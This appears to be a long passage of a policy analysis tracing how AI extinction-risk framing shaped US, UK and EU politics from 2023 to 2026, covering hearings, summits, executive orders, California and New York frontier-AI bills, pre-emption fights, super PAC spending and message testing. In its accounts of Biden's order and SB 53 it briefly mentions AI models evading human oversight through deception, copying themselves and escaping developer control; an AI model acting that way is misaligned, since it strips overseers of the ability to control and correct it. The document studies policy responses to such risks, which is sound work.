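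On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the government might require licences and tests for models above some threshold of capability. Senator Richard Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with the Senate to regulate them, according to the official record, the US Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

Extinction barely came up. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman may have meant the threat to jobs, which Blumenthal called his own "biggest nightmare". This replaced an unfamiliar danger with one his voters already knew, and Altman answered the question about jobs. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman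 had not named his worst fear. Altman then said only that the industry might cause "significant harm to the world".

Senators from both parties backed a new federal agency at the hearing, as the law firm Pillsbury noted. In July, seven companies made voluntary promises to the White House about testing and security, the closest thing to an obligation that summer. In September, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published an outline of a licensing law, but Congress never voted on it.

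On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had not signed the pause letter. The statement was easy to sign, and easy for politicians to repeat, because it asked for no particular action.

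Ursula von der Leyen (2023), president of the European Commission, read the extinction warning to the European Parliament in September. Her main remedies were to finish the EU's AI Act, which the Commission had proposed two years before the warning, and to create a scientific panel like the one on climate change. Rishi Sunak (2023), in his *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, read the warning in London on 26 October, but added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk and that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, on top of £100 million for a safety taskforce, and promised almost £1 billion for a supercomputer. Twelve days later, the King's Speech set out the government's bills for the coming year, which did not include a general law on AI. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) reported that critics of the omission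 included a parliamentary committee.

At Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and of problems in controlling them, but did not use the word "extinction". They resolved to cooperate and encouraged companies to be open about how they would manage dangerous capabilities, but took on no duties themselves. The summit's most durable results were an international scientific report led by Bengio and the attention the summit brought to the new institute.

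President Biden had gone further two days before the summit with *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The order opens with the risks of fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs and harm to national security. Loss of control appears in its definition of the models it covered, which included models that could evade human oversight through deception. Companies had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, how they protected it from theft, and how it performed in safety tests, including tests of whether it could copy itself. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. The order did not require companies to get permission before releasing a model, even if they had reported that it was dangerous.

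The European Union imposed the most substantial duties. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators strengthened the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The final 2024 text requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. Its preamble also repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

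### Why the window opened

Kingdon's three streams explain the timing fairly well, and also why governments imposed so few obligations. In the problem stream, *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2024) treats the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing event and argues that it gave large technology companies still more power. The launch was an unusual focusing event because it was a successful product rather than an accident. Officials could try ChatGPT themselves, and Blumenthal opened his hearing with a fake recording of his own voice reading remarks it had written. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, which gave the warnings an unusually respected advocate.

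Only some of the proposals in the policy stream were ready to adopt. Specialists, some of them with money from Open Philanthropy, had worked for years on how to test models for dangerous abilities and how to track computing power. Governments could quickly and cheaply turn those ideas into a reporting threshold or a small testing institute. Nobody had a workable licensing system, which would have needed a definition of a safe model and an agency able to check whether models met it. In 2023, governments mostly adopted testing and reporting measures and talked about licensing.

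In the politics stream, senators from both parties said repeatedly in May that they regretted having left social media companies alone. No party leader had yet made AI safety a partisan cause. Biden could sign an order without waiting for a divided Congress, and Sunak probably wanted a subject on which Britain could lead outside the EU. A week after the pause letter, his government had published a white paper proposing no new law or regulator. Seven months later it hosted the summit. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) attributes Britain's change of approach to a sense of crisis and to the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. The change affected British institutions and diplomacy much more than British law.

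Politicians seem to have followed other people's arguments. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) read opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards and found, in preliminary results, that academics were steering the debate while politicians stayed relatively quiet. Sweden may not be typical, but scientists also wrote or signed most of the texts that Sunak and von der Leyen relied on.

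### The case against extinction warnings

In *Scientific American* in 2023, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender urged people to concentrate on the harm AI was already doing and ignore "end-of-humanity hype". An editorial in *Nature* that June made much the same case. Before the Bletchley summit, experts complained in Computer Weekly (*Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*) that the government was too focused on speculative catastrophes. Trade unions and digital rights groups organised an open letter saying the summit had shut out the workers and communities AI affected most.

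*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that people can care about both sorts of risk, and that even a low probability deserves attention when the possible damage is enormous. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) had already connected the two, arguing that social and political damage from existing AI could make other existential risks worse. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the distraction argument step by step. One version holds that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and much of the talk of extinction.

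Other critics suspected self-interest. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI research group, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused large companies of using the fear of extinction to get rules that would hurt open-source competitors. Meta gave its models away, so it had a commercial interest too. A licensing system probably would have favoured companies that could afford the lawyers. But OpenAI had privately lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act, and in May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". He had little reason to drop licensing if it would have benefited OpenAI so much, although he may have been adjusting to a new president. Biden's reporting rule also applied only to the largest developers, so it did not keep small ones out.

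The complaint that the warnings were speculative was harder to answer. Sunak himself said that some experts thought humanity would never lose control of AI. Even if a low probability of catastrophe justifies action, officials still have to decide how low is too low and which remedy to choose. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher who thought the risks were real, warned of a "boy-who-cried-wolf" effect (Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*). He argued that campaigners usually hedged their claims, but busy officials remembered the dire scenario and forgot the caveats. His example was biological weapons, where advocates had left some decision-makers with an exaggerated sense of urgency and lost credibility when tests suggested that existing models were of limited help. Six months after he wrote, Anthropic put stricter protections on a new model because it could no longer rule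 out that the model would help people with basic training to make such weapons. Those warnings now look early rather than false, but the advocates had already lost some trust.

### Testing the distraction claim

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether extinction warnings distract readers from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans, then 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, then 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes cherry-picking results harder. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophe, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York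 Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

Headlines about catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale (0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third). The same rating for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12, although the second increase could be chance. In the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and AI more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which suggests that a ten-point scale is a poor way to compare harms as different in size as biased software and human extinction.

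One result suggested that reading about catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who did so rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so they adjusted the p-values to allow for results that look significant by luck. The adjusted value here was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero. A small distraction effect remains possible, but there's no good evidence of one in individual readers.

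Many of the critics were worried about institutions, and a headline experiment provides little evidence about those. Participants read for a few minutes and then answered questions that reminded them of AI's immediate harms. Newspaper editors and committee chairs get no such reminder, and they have to leave something out to make room for extinction. During the pandemic, people paid less attention to climate change but remained about as worried by it, and newsrooms and legislatures could be distracted in the same way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments leave open the effects on agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. A better test would count hearings, news stories and grants on each kind of harm before and after the spring of 2023.

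Government actions in 2023 offer weak and mixed evidence on whether extinction warnings drew attention away from existing harms. Biden's order dealt at length with discrimination, workers' rights and privacy, so the warnings had not displaced those subjects. Sunak's government focused its funding and its summit on the most advanced models and offered no general bill on existing harms, which fits the critics' account better. But it had already chosen light regulation in 2022, before anyone in government was giving speeches about extinction.

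### The reversal

By late 2023, technology investors and engineers who wanted faster progress were calling people who warned of catastrophe "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists. In *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, James Heale (2023) suggested "Dr Doom" as a nickname for the prime minister. In October the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto that listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas holding technology back, although the people behind them had spent the year arguing with each other. In November OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, then took him back within five days, after almost all the staff threatened to leave. The board had said Altman was not candid with it, but many commentators treated the episode as a defeat for the doomers. The label let people dismiss a warning by mocking whoever gave it, but it is much less clear that it changed many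 minds outside the industry.

The opposition also became better organised. After the fight over a California safety bill, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, Leicht expected opponents to do better next time because they now knew each other and which attacks worked. He also thought safety advocates had been hurt by their associations. In Europe they had become linked with campaign groups that the right disliked, and elsewhere their proposals resembled what the leading developers wanted, which made other critics suspicious.

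The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". It did not mention extinction. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (Counsel Stack). Three days later he signed a new order directing officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one and to write an action plan (Federal Register, 2025).

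Also on 20 January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones and appeared to cost much less. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. Advocates of the competition framing now had their own focusing event.

The next large summit, which its French hosts called the AI Action Summit, took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February. President Macron used it to promote €109 billion of investment. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He added that when a massive incumbent asked for safety rules, people should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Ng and LeCun had made the same argument sixteen months earlier. The United States and Britain declined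 to sign the final declaration. Britain complained, among other things, that the declaration did not adequately address national security.

That week Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would study weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but he had the centre continue testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

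Trump's action plan, *Winning the Race*, came out on 23 July 2025. Most of it was about removing rules, building data centres and selling American AI abroad. It directed officials to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk. It also directed them to evaluate the most advanced models for threats to national security, and to support research on understanding and controlling AI systems.

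### Fatigue, backlash or a new president

Fatigue explains the least, because most Americans had never worried enough about AI to grow tired of hearing about it. The best candidate for a fatigue effect is the loss of credibility that Leicht described, but it involved a limited number of officials, and the evidence for it is largely his own observation. Attention moved on, as Downs or Hilgartner and Bosk would have predicted, since no disaster had occurred to renew the drama.

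The change of government explains why the order was revoked and the American institute renamed. A Democratic successor to Biden would probably have kept the order and the institute's old name. Biden had also made the order easy to cancel by acting without Congress, although Congress was so divided that he may have had no other way to act. The order ended, but both institutes survived with new names and much of the same testing work, which supports Downs's observation that organisations tend to outlive the excitement that created them.

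Andreessen's manifesto and Vance's speech were backlash, because both men were responding directly to the safety argument and the people who made it. The campaign against the California bill is harder to classify, because some opponents rejected the bill's premises and others objected mainly to its costs. The Republican platform was a partisan cue, and its complaint about left-wing ideas applied to the passages on equity in Biden's executive order at least as much as to the order's rules on dangerous models.

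None of this explains Britain or the EU very well. Labour won the British election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the companies that make the most powerful models, but a year later it had not introduced a bill. The European Commission dropped its proposed law on liability for harm from AI in the week of the Paris summit. Von der Leyen had commissioned a report on Europe's competitiveness from Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, in the same 2023 speech in which she read out the extinction warning. His report, published in September 2024, blamed regulation for part of Europe's weakness in technology. Britain and the EU still described the risks as serious, but they had come to see slow growth and dependence on other countries' technology as more urgent.

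British and American officials kept the parts of the existential-risk framing that they could describe as national security, mainly weapons and cyberattacks. They were much more willing to drop bias and misinformation, the present harms that critics had said the extinction warnings would crowd out.

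## State laws, federal pre-emption and campaign money, 2024–2026

While national governments were losing interest in binding rules for AI, American states kept writing them. California's legislature passed two bills aimed at catastrophic risk, and New York's passed one. The AI industry asked Congress for pre-emption, a national rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. In 2026, AI companies and their critics also spent heavily on elections. Because supporters used much the same language for several quite different bills, these fights offer a rough test of how much framing mattered compared with lobbying, money and the content of the bills.

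### California's two bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both California bills. The first, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to set up protections against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon it helped someone make, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It would also have required yearly outside audits from 2026 and created a state Board of Frontier Models.

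If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model just over the threshold, those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million.

Supporters mostly talked about weapons, cyberattacks and common sense. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed the bill, as did Elon Musk, actors, youth groups and women's groups. Anthropic, which had asked for changes and got many of them, said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Opponents, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that the bill would hurt start-ups and open-source software and drive developers out of California, and that Congress should set safety rules. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it well-intentioned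 but ill-informed. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* attributes the unease of politicians like Pelosi to fear of angering large technology companies.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted that there was a problem to solve and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them in risky settings, so it would burden harmless uses of large models and miss dangerous small ones. He added that he had signed more than a dozen bills in the previous 30 days on "specific, known risks" from AI. Bills on present harms therefore fared better that month than the bill on catastrophic risk, though they also imposed much lighter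 requirements on the largest companies.

A veto message contains the reasons a governor wants people to hear. Newsom opened his by pointing out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener's office complained that Newsom's criticisms contradicted each other, since he thought the bill went both too far and not far enough, and that the governor's office had not raised them while the bill could still be amended. One of the bill's sponsors blamed the influence of a "deep pocketed tech industry". That is plausible, but the legislature had passed the bill by a wide margin despite the industry's opposition.

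Newsom appointed a working group of experts, which reported in June 2025. Wiener then built his second bill, SB 53, on its recommendations. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) called the bill a "light-touch approach" that relied on transparency. Developers would have to publish how they assessed and managed catastrophic risks, but the bill set no standard for how well they had to do it. It also had no release ban, no compulsory shutdown capability and no new board. The committee proposed outside audits from 2030, but the bill Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, did not include them.

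The signed law requires the largest developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report serious incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

The duties on companies changed far more between SB 1047 and SB 53 than the language did, so a milder description is unlikely to explain why the second bill succeeded. In one respect, SB 53 contained more talk of disaster. Its main legal term was "catastrophic risk", where SB 1047 had used "critical harm", and its definition of that risk included a model evading its developer's control, which is close to the centre of the existential-risk framing. The reassuring language was not new either. Wiener had described SB 1047 as "common sense" safeguards, and the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor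 Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) used nearly the same phrase for SB 53.

The governor presented the law as good for business, as the title of his announcement suggests, which probably made it easier to sign. But he could hardly have said the same of SB 1047 while the state's main AI companies were telling reporters it would drive them away.

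Two technology industry groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, still opposed SB 53, and GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that some of the industry's largest companies spent millions on a late campaign against it. KQED's headline, however, described the law as tailored to the industry's tastes. Both accounts can be right, because companies may prefer no law but still tolerate a weak one. Anthropic endorsed the bill, which made it harder for other developers to call compliance impossible.

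The political circumstances changed between the two bills, as well as their content. President Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI, so Newsom could present the state as filling a gap. In a statement quoted in MLex's *California AI safety law targeting large tech companies enacted by governor* (2025), he said California was protecting its residents while pressing Washington to set national standards. The bill he signed also contained recommendations from experts he had chosen. Two bills and one governor are too few cases to show how much each factor mattered, but a change of framing is the weakest explanation for the different outcome.

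### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was similarly scaled back, but without a veto. Its sponsors were Assembly member Alex Bores, who has a background in computer science, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Both chambers passed it by large majorities in June 2025. Like SB 1047, that version banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm, and its penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

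In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterwards. Technology companies and trade groups lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul for six months, and she first proposed replacing most of the text with SB 53's. In December 2025 she signed a compromise that dropped the release ban and cut the penalties by 90 per cent, but kept a faster deadline than California's for reporting incidents and created an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

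| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 10% of training compute cost | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
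| Maximum penalty, later violations | 30% of training compute cost | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |

Bores and Gounardes could keep talking about catastrophe and still get a law, but like Wiener, they had to give up the power to keep a product off the market. In both states, the existential-risk framing helped determine what the law was about, while companies and governors had more say over how much it required.

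### Unlikely allies against pre-emption

The companies' larger aim was to stop states from legislating at all. In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to President Trump's main tax and spending bill, which passed the House 215 to 214. Few people had noticed the clause. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known about it and would have voted against the bill if she had.

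In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving federal broadband money, so that it would comply with the rules for budget bills. By then it had opponents who agreed on little else. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the House version, and seventeen Republican governors asked the Senate to remove the clause. Child-safety groups said it would block laws protecting children from chatbots and online abuse. Trade unions, AI safety groups and the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon also opposed it.

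Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, mattered most. Her state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She and Cruz negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with exceptions for child safety and artists, but she abandoned it a day later, after critics said the exceptions were too weak. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium.

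Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the lopsided vote suggests. Once the compromise had collapsed, the moratorium was going to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. But it had earlier had a serious chance of passing, and the arguments about children and states' rights are a good part of the reason it failed. They gave conservatives a way to vote against the technology industry and their own party's leaders without endorsing regulation in general. Moving an issue into a different existing policy area is one of the four partisan triggers that Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff identified, and here it helped prevent a party-line vote. Arguments about extinction played very little part in the public debate.

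The broadband condition meant that states could lose federal funds, so senators from rural states had a financial reason to object. Attorneys general and governors were also defending their own powers. Framing probably helped these groups work together, but many of them would have opposed the clause however anyone described it.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pre-empt state AI laws, through the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and other officials to withhold some broadband money from states with laws they considered burdensome. The order also asked for a draft federal law that would override state rules but leave child-safety laws alone. Blackburn and her allies had persuaded the White House to exempt those laws, but not to give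 up pre-emption in general.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, which gives way only if it conflicts with the Constitution, an act of Congress, or a rule that Congress has authorised an agency to make. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a 269-page draft of such an act. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years in return for twice-yearly audits of the leading developers. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

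By early December 2026 Congress had not pre-empted the states, and the newsletter *Transformer* reported that none of the three main federal bills would override stronger state laws. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* treats a court case over Colorado's AI law as the main test of how far the federal government can go. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since the order.

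### The money on each side

Both sides also tried to influence who was elected to the next Congress, mainly through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest AI network, started in August 2025 with around $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors. It wanted light regulation and one national set of rules. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry as combining the innovation and competition framings when it argues to policymakers that fifty different sets of state rules would slow development and help China.

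The rival network, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave it $1 million. His company gave millions more to an associated non-profit, but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic did not allow the non-profit to spend that money on elections. Each network had one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that both sides of the debate were also spending on state races.

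AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to figures from the tracker Tech Influence Watch cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). More than a quarter went to one race, the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in which Bores ran. Leading the Future had named him as its first target in November 2025 because of the RAISE Act. It spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him.

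Leading the Future's advertisements to Manhattan Democrats attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a software company that sells to the federal immigration agency. They hardly argued against AI regulation, which would have been a less damaging line of attack in that district. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, had used the same method in 2024, when much of its advertising never mentioned cryptocurrency. Public First also emphasized issues other than extinction. Its Republican committee promoted Blackburn as a defender of children online and Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska as someone who would keep advanced chips away from China. Consultants were free to choose any message and mostly chose issues that voters already cared about, which is some evidence of which framings they thought were strong.

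Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The networks then became much quieter. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and campaign-finance observers told him that the committees had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Some of the races that did attract their money were these:

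| Race | AI super PAC spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores (Leading the Future); about $15 million for him (Public First) | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham, Republican (Leading the Future's Republican committee and a pro-data-centre committee) | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st district, House | $590,000 for Aaron Flint, Republican (Leading the Future) | Flint lost |
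| Florida 25th district, House | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz, Democrat (Leading the Future); $857,000 for Scott Singer, Republican (Public First) | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts, Republican (Public First) | Ricketts won |

The industry spent more on the South Carolina race than on any other competitive general election. Annie Andrews, the Democrat, attacked her opponent over the money, calling her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures the same night.

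### What the results can prove

Political committees like to publish their win rates, but these are a poor measure of influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake's figures. Candidates backed by Fairshake won 84 of 92 races, or 91 per cent, mostly because the committee gave money to people who were going to win anyway. They won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive races, or 56 per cent.

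Losses are also weak evidence. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by crypto and AI committees had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result. But most of that money came from the crypto industry, and Republicans of every kind did badly. Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats and were heading for at least 258 of the 435 House seats, according to *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026). Without AI money, Graham might still have lost South Carolina, perhaps by more. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by Public First or Leading the Future lost, so the results aren't a vote for AI safety either.

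Bores's defeat is equally ambiguous. His supporters in the AI debate outspent his opponents by nearly two to one, so industry money alone can't explain it. Lasher's position on AI also gave voters little reason to treat the primary as a referendum on the issue. Measuring the effect of the advertising would have required running it in some randomly chosen areas and not in others. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 such field experiments from other campaigns in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), and their best estimate of the average effect on general-election voters was zero. Effects were larger in primaries, where voters can't simply follow a party label.

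Super PACs can also influence politicians who never face their advertisements. If a legislator drops a bill because of what happened to Bores, the $8 million will have had an effect even if it changed no votes in New York. White argues that this fear was the main source of the crypto committees' power in Congress and that the November elections weakened it. That seems likely for AI too, and Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But there is no record of the bills that legislators decided not to introduce, and Leading the Future still had just over $20 million when the elections ended.

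### When business usually wins

Research on lobbying is a better guide to what to expect than one election. Pepper Culpepper argues that companies do best on issues voters ignore, based largely on the rules for hostile takeovers in several European countries and Japan. Few voters followed these rules, and managers usually got what they wanted. Managers had much less control over executive pay, which many voters did follow. Mark Smith reached a compatible conclusion about the United States in *American Business and Political Power* (2000). He found that the issues that most united American businesses also tended to be prominent and ideological, and that policy on those issues depended more on elections and public opinion than on lobbying.

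The moratorium fits Culpepper's account closely. It passed the House as an obscure clause in an enormous bill and failed once governors, parents and musicians were talking about it. The RAISE Act fits in a different way, because legislators voted for the stronger version in public, but its penalties fell by 90 per cent during private negotiations that few New Yorkers followed.

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) offers a second explanation, which does not depend on framing. The study followed 98 issues in Washington for up to four years and found that policy did not change on most of them. The side with more money was only slightly more likely to win, partly because wealthy groups were often on both sides, but defenders of existing policy had a large advantage. The AI industry won when it defended the status quo against SB 1047, but lost repeatedly when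 it asked Congress to change the status quo by pre-empting state laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are exceptions to this pattern, though each became law only in a form that placed little burden on companies.

The two explanations are hard to separate with so few cases, but Leading the Future's decision to make an example of Bores looks like a mistake under Culpepper's explanation. The network had the money and access to work quietly, but it drew attention to a little-known state legislator and his technical bill by helping to make his race the most expensive House primary of the year. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". As a defeated candidate, he had reason to say so, but the industry pulled back from contested races that autumn, which suggests that its strategists had come to a similar view.

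## Jobs, children and the message tests, 2025 to mid-2026

The consultants who wrote advertisements for the AI super PACs in 2026 mostly avoided mentioning extinction, and many AI safety campaigners had come to favor a similar approach. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the previous decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The money helped people get jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government, but did little to win over the public. The campaigner Wilson complained that extinction had mostly dropped out of major media, and that reporters had covered the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman as a corporate drama.

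Polls found majorities worried about AI and in favour of regulation, yet there were no mass demonstrations and little grassroots pressure on politicians (Nadel, 2025, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*). The director of Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, called this a "mobilization gap". The change of government in Washington made the problem more urgent for campaigners, because access to officials was less useful under an administration that wanted fewer rules. Some began making social media videos, and others began testing which of AI's harms would get people to act.

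### What people said they worried about

The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 60 per cent worried about AI's effect on human relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69 per cent worried about a child forming a romantic relationship with an AI. But people ranked AI itself as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

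Women and people on lower incomes worried more than average. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that people see AI as part of a wider set of changes that make life more pressured and less secure. If so, campaigners can link AI to worries people already have, which is easier than creating new ones.

The evidence on whether fear of losing control of AI has changed is inconsistent. Trippenbach and colleagues write that it has held steady at around 60 per cent in various polls, including Seismic's. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says Seismic found that it had fallen from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. The two findings probably come from different questions, so they are weak evidence that extinction warnings made people less worried.

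### The message test

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

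Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons did modestly well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People tended to choose inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest. It ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

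Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could drag down the average. This happened to mental health, where people disliked the line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme would have scored about zero. The children's messages all did about equally well, which makes their average more dependable.

This method, called best–worst or maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly, as they often do when they score messages one at a time. A simple way to calculate a message's score is:

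score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

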